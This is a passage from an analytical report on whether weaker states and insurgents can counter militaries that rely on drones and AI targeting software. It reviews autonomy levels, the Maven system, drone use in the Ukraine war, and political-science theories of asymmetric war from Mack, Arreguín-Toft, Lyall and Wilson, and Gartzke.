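# Can weaker states and insurgents still counter militaries built on autonomy?

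## What is a military built on autonomy, and who counts as the weaker side?

Asymmetric war is war between parties of very unequal material power. The weaker side has fewer people, less money and industry, and smaller forces, however determined it may be. Stronger sides win most such wars, but France left Algeria, the United States left Vietnam and Afghanistan, and political scientists have spent half a century explaining why. Most of their explanations assume that the stronger side fights with soldiers, whose deaths reduce support for the government at home, and that those soldiers struggle to tell fighters from civilians. Both assumptions are now in doubt because armies send drones where they used to send patrols, and use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for targets in more imagery and intercepted communications than analysts could review. But the weaker side can buy cheap drones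 too, so the technology alone does not determine which side gains.

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out part of a military task, such as navigating or choosing a target, without a person directing it. A military built on autonomy relies on such machines, and on software that sorts intelligence, for much of the work that soldiers used to do. No army fits that description completely. Ukraine probably comes closest in its use of drones, but it is the weaker side in its war with Russia, so a more automated military is not necessarily the stronger one.

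### Degrees of autonomy

Nearly every modern weapon does something by itself, so autonomy depends on which parts of the task a person still performs. With the least autonomous weapons, a person performs all of them. The pilot of an FPV drone (a small, cheap aircraft flown through its own camera, usually into its target) watches a video feed and steers until impact. Jamming can cut the radio link between pilot and drone, so both sides in Ukraine fly a growing number of drones connected to the pilot by fibre-optic cable. These are very hard to jam but no more autonomous than radio-controlled ones.

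Automatic navigation gets a drone from place to place without a pilot steering it. In its simplest form, the drone follows a list of waypoints or returns to base when it loses contact with its pilot. More capable systems navigate without satellite signals by comparing camera images with stored images of the terrain. Cheap drones can now carry this technology. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already using a version of it in the 1980s, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons.

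With terminal guidance, a person picks the target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch of the flight. This matters because jamming is often worst close to what the enemy wants to protect. A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, demonstrated the process in a field near Kyiv for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The pilot flew the drone by hand, selected a car that an employee was driving down a dirt road, saw a red flash that meant the computer had locked on, and let go of the control stick. The drone then followed the car by itself. On this model, the computer controls up to the last 500 metres of the flight.

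At higher levels of autonomy, a person gives the machine an area to search or a kind of object to look for, and the machine finds a particular target and attacks it. This is much harder than following a car a person has already pointed out. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, notes that the drone has to tell a working vehicle from a wreck and a combatant from a bystander, on a computer small enough for an expendable aircraft to carry. The best object-detection models that run on such hardware perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions.

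Swarms, groups of drones that share information and divide the work among themselves, usually appear at the top of the scale, although the scale measures something else. A swarm could coordinate its own movements and still leave every choice of target to a person. One operator would, however, direct a group instead of flying a single aircraft.

The United States legally distinguishes weapons with terminal guidance from weapons that choose their own targets. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human input. The definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that a supervisor could still override. The classification depends on the human role, not on how sophisticated the software is.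 A drone with terminal guidance is only semi-autonomous, and an earlier version of the directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not select new targets after losing their communications link. Academic writers tend to refer to humans "in the loop" and "on the loop", which, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul*, correspond roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories.

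Other governments do not share this vocabulary. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, Ukraine's military used "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned", and Ukrainian law defined neither autonomy nor autonomous weapons. Headlines about autonomous drones can therefore mislead, since many describe a remotely piloted machine with one or two automatic functions.

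### Decision support and the Maven Smart System

A good deal of military AI is decision support, software that sorts intelligence and proposes targets or plans to people who decide. Lonergan, Weymouth and Godek's *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics?* lists it separately from autonomous manoeuvre and targeting. Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, adds that AI "is not actually a weapon". It is closer to the combustion engine, a general technology that makes many other things possible.

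The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the American software company Palantir supplies to the US military. It pools intelligence from many sources into a single display, where analysts assess the battlefield and planners decide what to strike and in what order. Development began in 2017. For most of its life Maven relied on computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, but it has recently added large language models such as Anthropic's Claude. According to a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official cited by Steckler, computer vision raised the pace from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and Claude raised it to 5,000.

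American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. That is about 340 a day, a small fraction of what Maven's operators could reportedly process, so a shortage of proposed targets probably did not limit the campaign. Israel has reportedly used its own systems, Lavender and Gospel, to generate potential targets in Gaza.

Decision support and terminal guidance threaten the weaker side in different ways. Terminal guidance makes jamming a less effective defence, which either side can exploit. Decision support makes it harder to hide, and it gives an advantage to whoever owns the satellites, surveillance aircraft and computing power it depends on.

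### What was in use at the end of 2026

The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2026) wrote in June that most drones were still remotely piloted or used simple automation such as following waypoints. Nothing from the autumn contradicts this. Of the more advanced forms of autonomy, terminal guidance is the most widely used in combat. By late October dozens of Ukrainian units were flying The Fourth Law's drone, and the company sells its guidance module for about $300. Steckler reports a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though the precision of the strikes remains low.

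Both sides also use navigation that works without satellite signals, mostly on long-range drones, which fly high enough to match the ground below with satellite pictures. Some Ukrainian models travel up to 600 miles this way. Autonomy on ground robots is further behind. Ukraine's robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that drones and robots had taken a Russian position without infantry. But The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that people steered the robots by remote control in a comparable operation in December 2024. The first combat test of AI navigation on a ground robot came only around the start of December 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026).

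It is harder to establish whether machines were choosing their own targets, and the answer changed during the year. Steckler wrote on 10 August that every unmanned system still needed at least one human pilot. Two weeks later the *New York Times* published an investigation of a Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, which killed three civilians. According to Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), operators had programmed a Molniya drone to fly to a petrol station, and on its approach the drone itself picked its final target, probably propane tanks. It had no antenna for communicating with an operator, and it flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage of drones from these attacks, along with code showing which objects the software had learned to recognise. The drone failed to get round a building and blew up short of the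 tanks. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

Ukrainian officials and experts, who have a stake in the story, interpreted the code. But Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, and the missing antennas are hard to explain any other way.

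Russia has since gone further, although how much further is unclear. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. But "autonomous guidance" can mean several things. AIN's study separates what Russia demonstrably uses (navigation without satellites, automatic lock-on, and guidance that continues after the link fails) from the ability to search for and choose targets, for which the study relies on Ukrainian intelligence.

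Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, has described a test in which drones had full authority to select and kill. Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, dates the test to about two years before it was reported in June 2026. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and officially Ukraine fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person (Small Wars Journal, 2026). That position looks strained, because Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently.

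Swarms remain immature. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a company with reason to promote them, described the state of swarming as "overstated". Humanoid soldiers are still at the announcement stage. Fedorov launched an "Army of Robots" in September. YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) gives its two goals as putting a humanoid robot into combat within six months and taking a Russian position without infantry within a year. The second goal seems inconsistent with Zelenskyy's announcement that Ukraine had already done this, unless Fedorov means to make it routine.

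### Weaker states and insurgents

In this report, the weaker side is the one with less material power than its opponent. If will to fight counted as strength, the side that held out longest would be stronger by definition, and its success would need no explanation.

The weaker side can be a state or an insurgent group. A weaker state, such as Ukraine against Russia or Iran against the United States, has territory, factories and regular forces. An insurgent group is an armed movement that fights a government or an occupying army for control of all or part of a country. It has few fixed assets and depends on concealment. Its fighters live among civilians or in difficult terrain and choose when to appear.

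Automation may help a weaker state but hurt an insurgent group. A state can manufacture drones by the million, as Ukraine does, and put machines in trenches where it lacks infantry. But it also has airfields, power stations and missile depots, which it cannot hide for long from an enemy with satellites and a system like Maven. An insurgent group has fewer such targets, and cheap drones may give it its first aircraft. But it relies mostly on concealment, so it loses more than a state does if constant surveillance and good software expose the people it hides among. It also has fewer soldiers to ambush if the stronger side can patrol with machines.

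Many armed groups fall between states and insurgents. The Houthis govern Yemen's capital and fire ballistic missiles across the Red Sea, so, like a state, they have launchers and depots that an enemy can look for, though they can hide them in the mountains.

### What counts as winning

The weaker side seldom destroys its enemy's army, and seldom needs to. It can win by surviving, by making the stronger side withdraw, or by extracting concessions that the stronger side had refused before the war. Survival is the hardest of these to judge, because it amounts to victory when the stronger side set out to overthrow or eliminate its opponent, but to very little when the stronger side only wanted to punish it. A fair judgment of who won compares the outcome with each side's aims.

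Iran shows that the test is useful but uncomfortable to apply. In Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), Scharre observed that after 39 days of fighting, the Iranian government remained in place and still had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States had not achieved its objectives. In July, CNAS's *Paul Scharre* (2026) introduced an interview with him by describing the smaller country as the one that "appears to have emerged with the advantage". Iran had also absorbed some 13,000 strikes. A government can outlast its attacker and leave its people much poorer, so whether it won depends on whose losses one counts.

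Coercive power is the ability to make others comply by force or the threat of it, abroad or at home. Firepower contributes to it, but the target still has to decide that giving in is better than holding on, and thousands of strikes may not bring about that decision. The definition includes coercion at home because a ruler who depends on soldiers and police needs them to obey. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that swarms could instead let one leader control an army of ten million drones. Lonergan cites the remark as an example of excitement running ahead of analysis, which is a reasonable view given the state of swarming in 2026 but may not hold for the next decade.

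Four things have let the weaker side win in the past. It has often had more at stake than its opponent, an imbalance that the political scientist Andrew Mack made famous, and so has tolerated losses for longer. It has avoided the enemy's strength by drawing out the war and refusing battles it would lose, a strategy central to Ivan Arreguín-Toft's account. It has hidden its fighters among civilians or in rough country, where, as Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson argue, an army that travels in vehicles learns little about whom it is fighting. And it has had outside help, whether weapons, money or a border its fighters could retreat across.

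## Why have weaker sides sometimes won wars?

Weaker sides have usually lost, but less often over time. Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* counts 200 wars between 1800 and 2003 in which one side had far more people and troops than the other. The stronger side won 71.5 percent of them, but its share of wins fell from 88.2 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 79.5 percent in the second half, 65.1 percent in the first half of the twentieth century and 48.8 percent from 1950 to 1999.

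The figures probably overstate how often the weaker side wins. They include only wars with about 1,000 battle deaths a year, which leaves out uprisings that police put down quickly. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, including the Korean War. But armies' record against weak opponents got worse over time even as they became far more powerful, and neither choice obviously explains that trend, since the same rules apply to every period.

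### Total war for one side, limited war for the other

France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000, but lost in 1954 despite having nearly 200,000 troops there. Within twenty years, an American force of 500,000 had also failed and withdrawn. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) tries to explain how insurgents could make a great power withdraw when they could not invade it.

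Mack's answer starts from the insurgents' inability to threaten the stronger side's survival. The war is therefore limited for the stronger side but total for the insurgents, who face occupation. Mack is known for this asymmetry of interests, which mainly affects the stronger side's own politics. Fighting takes priority over everything else a government does in a total war, but in a limited war it competes with welfare spending, low taxes and other ambitions, and people who lose out can reasonably ask why they should.

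Mack separates the direct costs of war, which are dead soldiers and lost equipment, from its indirect costs, which are psychological and political. Insurgents inflict direct costs mainly to produce indirect ones. As the war drags on, the government may have to raise taxes or conscript more men, soldiers become less willing to risk their lives, and the public starts to question methods it would accept if the country were in danger. Mack points out that the bombing of Dresden caused no moral outrage in Britain, while the bombing of Vietnam caused a great deal in America. Eventually the quarrel about the war adds to these costs by crowding out everything else the government wants to do. Leaders then concede because they have no choice, and seldom because anyone has changed their minds.

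The weaker side only has to keep fighting. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's 1969 remark that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose". Mack also draws on Mao Zedong and the Vietnamese general Vo Nguyen Giap to explain why the stronger side cannot simply send enough troops to win. If its troops spread out to control territory, they are easy to attack, but if they concentrate for safety, they leave the rest of the country to the insurgents. Reinforcements ease that problem but increase the burden of the war at home, while withdrawals reduce the burden but make the problem worse.

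Algeria is Mack's best example. When the National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt in 1954, the French interior minister, François Mitterrand, declared that the only negotiation was war. France eventually sent 400,000 men. In 1957 General Jacques Massu destroyed the FLN's organisation in Algiers, and the FLN never regained the military initiative. Yet within four years France gave up the fight. Charles de Gaulle granted the rebels everything they had originally demanded and more, with the support of most French voters. Massu's men had used torture widely, which helped turn French opinion against the war, but Mack thinks the main cause was the burden the war placed on the French themselves.

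The Tet offensive of 1968 also shows how the result of a battle can differ from the outcome of a war. Communist forces attacked across South Vietnam and, by the American body count, were heavily defeated. Yet President Lyndon Johnson decided not to run again, and the US government refused its commanders' request for another 200,000 men, the first time it had turned down such a request. The United States had not run out of soldiers, since its force in Vietnam peaked at less than a quarter of one percent of the American population.

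Mack did not claim that this always happens. The Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 before political opposition had time to grow, and it cared a great deal about keeping both countries. He also assumed that insurgents could survive, which is the hardest part of their task. Events soon supported one of his arguments. Portugal, a dictatorship, was still fighting in its African colonies when he wrote, and some writers thought that a regime able to silence dissent could fight such wars indefinitely. Mack replied that the divisions would appear within the ruling elite instead. In the spring of 1974, before his article came out, army officers overthrew the government, and by the end of 1975 Portugal had left Africa.

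Arreguín-Toft accepts that political pressure forces stronger sides out, but he doubts that unequal power creates it. States sometimes care intensely about small wars. Britain fought the two Boer republics in 1899 because it thought the sea route to India, and so its empire, depended on southern Africa, and American leaders came to see their country's credibility as at stake in Vietnam. Mack's theory also does not explain why some unequal wars end in weeks and others take a decade. The most damaging of Arreguín-Toft's three objections is that if unequal power were enough to produce unequal resolve, weaker sides should have won about as often in the 1820s as in the 1970s, and they did not.

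### How the two sides' strategies fit together

Arreguín-Toft's own explanation, strategic interaction, is that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. Direct strategies attack the enemy's armed forces and so its ability to fight, while indirect strategies attack its will to fight. He assumes that the stronger side is the attacker and considers one direct and one indirect strategy for each side.

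In a direct attack, the stronger side uses its forces to capture or destroy the enemy's forces and so gain control of what the enemy values, such as its capital. Barbarism is the systematic violation of the laws of war for a military or political purpose, including the murder and torture of non-combatants, concentration camps and the bombing of targets with no military value. Direct defence means using armed forces to stop the attacker from taking territory, people or resources. It can include a limited first strike, such as Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. In guerrilla warfare, the weaker side organises part of society to inflict losses on the enemy, above all lost time, using fighters trained to avoid battle. Guerrillas need a sanctuary, either difficult terrain or a border their enemy will not cross, and a population willing to supply them with food, information and recruits.

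The four possible pairings produce these expected winners:

| | Weaker side uses direct defence | Weaker side uses guerrilla warfare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger side uses direct attack** | Stronger side | Weaker side |
| **Stronger side uses barbarism** | Weaker side | Stronger side |

When both sides fight directly, nothing offsets the difference in power, and the stronger side wins quickly. Guerrillas facing a direct attack give up ground and wait, while the attacker's firepower kills civilians and brings the guerrillas recruits. Barbarism against a direct defence now usually means bombing cities to break a government's will. Arreguín-Toft argues that this tends to harden the government's will, as German bombing did in London. Barbarism can work against guerrillas because it destroys the sanctuary and the population they rely on. In the Murid War of 1830–59, Russian columns could not reach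 Chechen fighters who struck from the beech forests and vanished. The Russians eventually felled the forests, brought up heavy artillery and shelled the mountain strongholds until resistance collapsed.

The strategies affect the outcome through delay. Leaders of a much stronger side expect to win quickly and tell their publics so. When victory does not come, they have to escalate or look incompetent, and the political pressure that Mack described takes effect only then. Arreguín-Toft thus keeps Mack's mechanism but limits when it applies.

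To test the theory, he coded the wars of 1800 to 1998 in the Correlates of War data, a standard list of wars, and included those with a power ratio of at least 5:1. He calculated it like this:

Power ratio = (stronger side's population × its armed forces ÷ 2) ÷ (weaker side's population × its armed forces)

Arreguín-Toft multiplies each side's population by its number of troops, then halves the stronger side's product because a great power has commitments elsewhere. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, for a product of 485 trillion, or 242.5 trillion after halving. North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops, for a product of 4.9 trillion. The ratio is roughly 50:1. Arreguín-Toft puts it at 49:1 for the two countries alone and about 53:1 when he adds the allies that sent combat troops.

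Multiplying population by troops makes the threshold lower than it looks. A state with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many troops as its opponent narrowly passes the 5:1 test. The formula also leaves out technology. Arreguín-Toft's results imply that Japan was the weaker side when it beat China in 1894–95, and that Israel was when it beat its neighbours in 1967, though both had better forces than their opponents. An army that replaced half its soldiers with drones would count as half as powerful.

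The results support the theory, up to a point. Weaker sides won nearly 30 percent of the wars overall. Stronger sides won 76 percent of same-approach wars, and weaker sides won 63 percent of opposite-approach wars. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Counting the wars in the article's appendix gives the numbers behind the percentages:

| | Same approach | Opposite approach |
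|---|---|---|
| Number of wars | just under 150 | 22 |
| Wars the weaker side won | 35 | 14 |
| Average length in years | 2.69 | 4.86 |

The weaker side does clearly better in opposite-approach wars, but these are rare. Thirty-five of its 49 victories came in same-approach wars, which the theory predicts it will lose. Because opposite-approach wars are rare, the theory also explains little of the rise in the weaker side's success rate. Their share of all wars rose from 5.9 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22.2 percent after 1950. If each type of war had kept its average result, that change would have raised the weaker side's success rate by only about 6 percentage points. The actual rise was about 39 points.

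Another weakness is that Arreguín-Toft coded the strategies after the wars were over. Under one of his rules, a bombing campaign counts as barbarism if it keeps killing civilians after assessments suggest it is not working, so a failing campaign is more likely to be put in the category that his theory predicts will fail. When the strategies changed during a war, he used the last pairing, but a strategy may have come last because it ended the war.

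Vietnam shows how much judgement it takes to classify a war by strategy. Arreguín-Toft divides the American war into four contests. The Rolling Thunder bombing of the North was barbarism against a direct defence, and it failed. In the battles between regular units, both sides fought directly and the Americans won. In the countryside, American units attacked guerrillas directly, relied on artillery and aircraft that killed villagers, and lost. The Phoenix programme, which targeted the Viet Cong's leaders for assassination, counts as barbarism against guerrillas, and it succeeded. All four results match the theory. To treat the war as a single case, he had to average them. The article's text describes the whole war as opposite-approach, but its appendix codes it as same-approach. The appendix also codes Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as same-approach, although the weaker side won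 both. Recoding all three would help his theory, raising the weaker side's success in opposite-approach wars from 14 in 22 to 17 in 25. But the inconsistent coding makes a result based on only 22 wars less reliable.

A grimmer exception in the appendix is the German war in South West Africa that began in 1904. The appendix treats it as opposite-approach, the type a stronger side should lose, but Germany won by driving the Herero people into the desert and killing most of them. Such cases support the political scientist Paul MacDonald's complaint that most studies of violence against civilians ignore colonial wars. In *Civilized Barbarism*, he assembled data on 193 of these wars from 1816 to 2003. He argues that colonial powers had distinctive strategic, normative and institutional reasons for harming civilians, so it may be misleading to treat their brutality simply as a strategy chosen to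 match the enemy's.

### What armies know about the people around them

Guerrillas survive a direct attack partly because the attacker cannot find them. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued that armies need to identify their enemies because selective violence works better than indiscriminate violence. Selective violence punishes particular people for what they have done, so others can stay safe by not doing the same. Indiscriminate violence gives civilians no reason to cooperate with the army, since cooperating does not protect them and joining the insurgents may. Armies learn whom to punish mostly from other civilians, who inform on their neighbours when they believe the army will still be there next month to protect them. Kalyvas expected, and largely found in a study of one region of Greece in the 1940s, that selective violence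 is most common where one side has control but not complete control, and less common where control is evenly split, because informing there is too dangerous.

*Rage Against the Machines* (2009), by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, covers 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Great powers won 81 percent of those they fought before the end of the First World War and 40 percent afterwards. Lyall and Wilson attribute the decline to mechanisation, which made it harder for armies to identify insurgents. Nineteenth-century soldiers marched on foot and lived partly off the land, so they dealt with local people constantly, if often brutally, and learned who was who. A mechanised army brings its own food and fuel, drives through villages and sleeps on bases. It can destroy almost anything it finds but knows less about whom to look for, and its mistakes make new enemies.

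To test this, they measured mechanisation by the number of soldiers an army had for each motor vehicle and estimated how this related to whether the state won, drew or lost, while accounting for other possible causes. Defeat was more likely for states with more mechanised armies, states that fought as foreign occupiers and states whose opponents had outside support. The evidence for explanations based on a state's power or type of government was mixed. Rough terrain did not favour insurgents, which fits poorly with accounts, including Arreguín-Toft's, that list mountains and forests among the guerrillas' advantages. Terrain may help particular groups without making much difference on average.

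Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions that served in northern Iraq in 2003–04. The 4th Infantry Division was built around tanks and other armoured vehicles. The 101st Airborne Division had far fewer vehicles for its size, patrolled more on foot and built better relations with local people, and it had more success in containing the insurgency. Comparing two units of one army in one war rules out many alternative explanations, but the 4th Division's area included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home town, where Americans could expect a worse reception however many vehicles they used.

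Later work on Iraq has cast doubt on the role of vehicles. In *Excessive Force or Armored Restraint?*, Van Wie and Walden (2023) compared American and British units district by district and month by month from 2004 to 2008, and found that mechanised units caused fewer accidental civilian casualties. They argue that a soldier on foot who comes under fire shoots back at once and may call in artillery, while a crew protected by armour has time to check the target and can fire a more accurate, stabilised gun. This advantage is greatest when the insurgents have no modern anti-tank missiles. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, studied wars from 1989 to 2016 and found no relationship between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed.

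Both studies weaken one step in Lyall and Wilson's argument, the claim that the mistakes of mechanised armies drive people to the other side. Neither directly contradicts their conclusions about who wins, since an army could kill few civilians and still fail to find the insurgents.

The same two researchers examine success more directly in case studies from the Iraq War. In the most prominent one, an American armoured brigade arrived in 2006 in Ramadi, then one of the most violent cities in Iraq, with close to a hundred insurgent attacks a day. The brigade cleared the city with tanks, then put more soldiers on foot and set up 12 outposts among the population. Violence fell steadily over nine months. Van Wie, a US Army infantry officer, concludes that how commanders use their forces matters more than how many vehicles they have. The cases all come from one war, but Ramadi shows that a heavily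 mechanised unit can choose to operate on foot.

MacDonald (2013) raises a broader objection, since mechanisation was not the only change that followed the First World War. *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* explains the outcomes by the politics of colonial rule, and rejects explanations based on the structure of armies or the determination of rebels. Many of the nineteenth-century victories came in wars of conquest, in which Europeans could often recruit allies among rival local rulers. By the 1950s the enemy was more often a nationalist movement that colonial rule had helped to create, and the colonial power's local allies had lost much of their authority. If MacDonald is right, mechanisation and defeat rose together without one causing the other. Arreguín-Toft anticipated a version of this argument. He wrote in his book that colonial wars may be a special case, but that someone then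 has to explain what made them special enough to override such large differences in power. MacDonald's explanation is plausible, and it fits the timing of the trend at least as well as mechanisation does.

### Occupation and outside support

Lyall and Wilson's finding about foreign occupiers fits Mack's argument. A foreign army gives groups that otherwise disagree a common enemy, and repression can unite them. Malaya was an exception. The insurgents there came mostly from the Chinese minority, and the Malay majority did not join them. Occupiers can also withdraw, which a government fighting rebels in its own country cannot do. Mack made the same point about white settlers in Algeria and Rhodesia, who fought harder than the governments behind them because they would lose everything if defeated.

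Outside support is harder to assess because it comes in several forms. Sponsors send weapons and money, and neighbouring states provide sanctuary. When the Phoenix programme damaged the Viet Cong's organisation in the South, many Viet Cong fighters retreated to Cambodia. Stronger sides also receive support, which a patron can withdraw. The United States paid most of the cost of France's war in Indochina, but it threatened to cut off Marshall Plan aid to the Netherlands unless the Dutch settled with the Indonesian nationalists. Mack regards that threat as the critical factor in the outcome in Indonesia, but he concludes that nothing general can be said about such pressure because it depends on the international politics of the moment.

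Arreguín-Toft checked whether outside help, rather than strategy, could explain his results. Even without such help, weaker sides were three times as likely to win when the two sides used opposite strategic approaches as when they used the same one. So outside support does not seem to be essential to a successful guerrilla war. Lyall and Wilson found that outside support for insurgents raises the risk of state defeat, but they may overstate its effect, because sponsors prefer to back insurgents who look capable of winning.

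### What each theory predicts about automation

On Mack's theory, automation should help the stronger side where battle deaths cause political trouble, because a government has less to explain to voters when it loses drones instead of conscripts. Machines could also watch territory that the stronger side has too few soldiers to hold, which would let it escape the dilemma that Mao and Giap described. The expense, the moral objections and the arguments at home would remain. Long-range drones complicate the theory, because Mack assumed that insurgents could not strike the stronger side's own territory. If they can, its public will feel the war sooner. But people under attack may also decide that they are fighting for survival, in which case Mack's theory implies that they will become more united and hold out longer.

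Under Arreguín-Toft's theory, the outcome depends on how the stronger side uses its machines. Sending drones to hunt guerrillas is still a direct attack, and the guerrillas should still be able to wait it out. Using software to bomb more targets a day should not help either if the aim is to break a government's will. Automation would change the outcome if it took away the guerrillas' sanctuary, as felling the forests did in Chechnya, because they would then have to fight on the stronger side's terms. It would also change the outcome if it made a long war easier for the stronger side to sustain, because guerrillas give up territory to gain time, and that helps them less against an enemy that can wait.

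Lyall and Wilson's argument is the most discouraging for an automated army, because automation would continue the change they blame for the decline, with even fewer soldiers talking to even fewer civilians. Such an army should find it harder to tell insurgents from everyone else, unless AI surveillance can supply what informants used to. Kalyvas's work gives a reason to doubt that it can do so completely, since people inform when they expect protection, and a drone overhead offers little protection against insurgents who come to the door at night. Van Wie and Walden's account of armoured crews suggests one advantage, since a remote operator is in no danger and has even more reason to wait and check before firing. But Van Wie concludes from Ramadi that the brigade needed people on foot once the fighting had died down.

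If MacDonald is right, automation should matter less than the others expect. An occupier with no credible local allies might kill insurgents more efficiently by replacing its patrols with drones, but it would still have no such allies, and someone would still have to govern the country.

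## Does sending machines instead of soldiers remove the pressure to give up?

Sending machines instead of soldiers probably removes only part of the pressure to give up. Mack described a chain of events from a guerrilla ambush to a government's decision to withdraw, and soldiers' deaths matter most near its start. Other steps depend on losses of money, time or reputation, which can happen even if no soldiers die.

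| Step in the chain | What it depends on | What changes if machines do the fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Insurgents survive and keep attacking | Time | Nothing, unless machines are better at finding them |
| They kill troops and destroy equipment | Mostly soldiers' deaths | Most losses are equipment |
| The government sends reinforcements, drafts men and raises taxes | Soldiers and money | It needs fewer conscripts but still has to pay |
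| Soldiers lose the will to fight | Soldiers' exposure to danger | The problem largely disappears |
| The public questions the methods | Reputation | The objections remain |
| The quarrel crowds out the government's other aims | Time, and all the costs above | It probably takes longer |

Machines would help the stronger side most with morale and reinforcement. In the last years of the Vietnam War, American troops mutinied, deserted and sometimes murdered officers who sent them on dangerous patrols, and some senior officers wanted to leave before the army fell apart. Mack also thought that insurgents should try to provoke the stronger side into sending more troops, because each reinforcement adds to the pressure at home to give up. Sending another thousand drones adds much less pressure.

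But the number of deaths does not fully explain why governments give up. Only 3 percent of the French forces in Indochina fought at Dien Bien Phu, yet the defeat destroyed the French government's will to continue. A government that had promised an easy victory with machines could suffer a similar shock. Laos is a closer precedent for a drone war. American bombing there created more refugees than it did in Vietnam but caused far less controversy, which Mack attributes to the exclusion of the press from the battle zones. Hiding the war from the public reduced the pressure at home, but the communists still took power in 1975.

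### Gartzke's three conclusions

*Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019) starts from a theory of why wars happen. Fighting is wasteful, so both sides would do better to agree in advance on whatever settlement the war would eventually produce. They often fail because neither knows how strong or determined the other is, and both have reasons to bluff. Fighting provides the missing information, and a war can end once the two sides agree about how the rest of it would go. Battles between machines show which side has the better machines but reveal much less about resolve, because a government that loses only machines has not lost what it values most.

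Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, concludes that conflict will become more frequent but less decisive as fighting puts fewer of a country's own people at risk. Leaders need less political support to start such a war. The weaker side then avoids battles it would lose, the stronger side can keep fighting, and neither learns enough about the other to settle. He later qualifies his claim that conflict will become more frequent. Where the machines' superiority is obvious, the weaker side may concede without fighting, while stronger states use force in places they once thought too unimportant. Automation might then change where wars happen more than how many there are.

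Gartzke also expects ground forces to gain the most from automation. Holding down a population takes many people, and he thinks this expense helped end European colonialism. "Heavy bombers and submarines are pretty poor at crowd control," he writes, but cheap ground robots could patrol streets and make occupation affordable again. That would ease the dilemma that Mao and Giap described, but also make it cheaper for rulers to repress their own citizens. No army has yet shown that it can police a population with robots. Ukraine's ground robots fight an enemy army, which is different from keeping order in a town. In a talk summarised in NSI's *Blood and Robots* (2020), Gartzke said that armies good at modern warfare tend to be bad at occupation.

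Gartzke's most troubling conclusion is that automation will weaken inhibitions against killing civilians. The weaker side usually wins by inflicting casualties, and soldiers have been the people within its reach. If machines replace those soldiers, destroying the machines achieves little, because the enemy will build more. The weaker side then has to accept defeat or attack people somewhere else. Gartzke expects it to attack the stronger side's leaders, supply lines and allies, and ultimately its population. He points to Somalia in 1993, where the deaths of 18 Americans in Mogadishu persuaded President Bill Clinton to withdraw.

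The same logic applies to the stronger side, and to wars in which both sides have robots. A government whose robots have all been destroyed can still refuse to surrender and build more. The winner may then bomb the loser's factories and, if that fails, its people. Britain and the United States built bomber fleets before the Second World War partly to avoid the casualties of trench warfare. When their crews could not hit military targets accurately, both countries bombed cities.

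Gartzke derives these conclusions from theory and does not test them statistically. His weakest assumption is that the stronger side will have no valuable people within reach. Someone has to launch, repair and guard the machines, and he accepts that while automation is incomplete, the remaining soldiers become especially attractive targets. For now, attacks are more likely to shift from patrols to bases and drone crews. Attacking civilians can also backfire. After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001, the United States invaded Afghanistan rather than withdrawing from the Middle East.

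### Why voters accept poor odds

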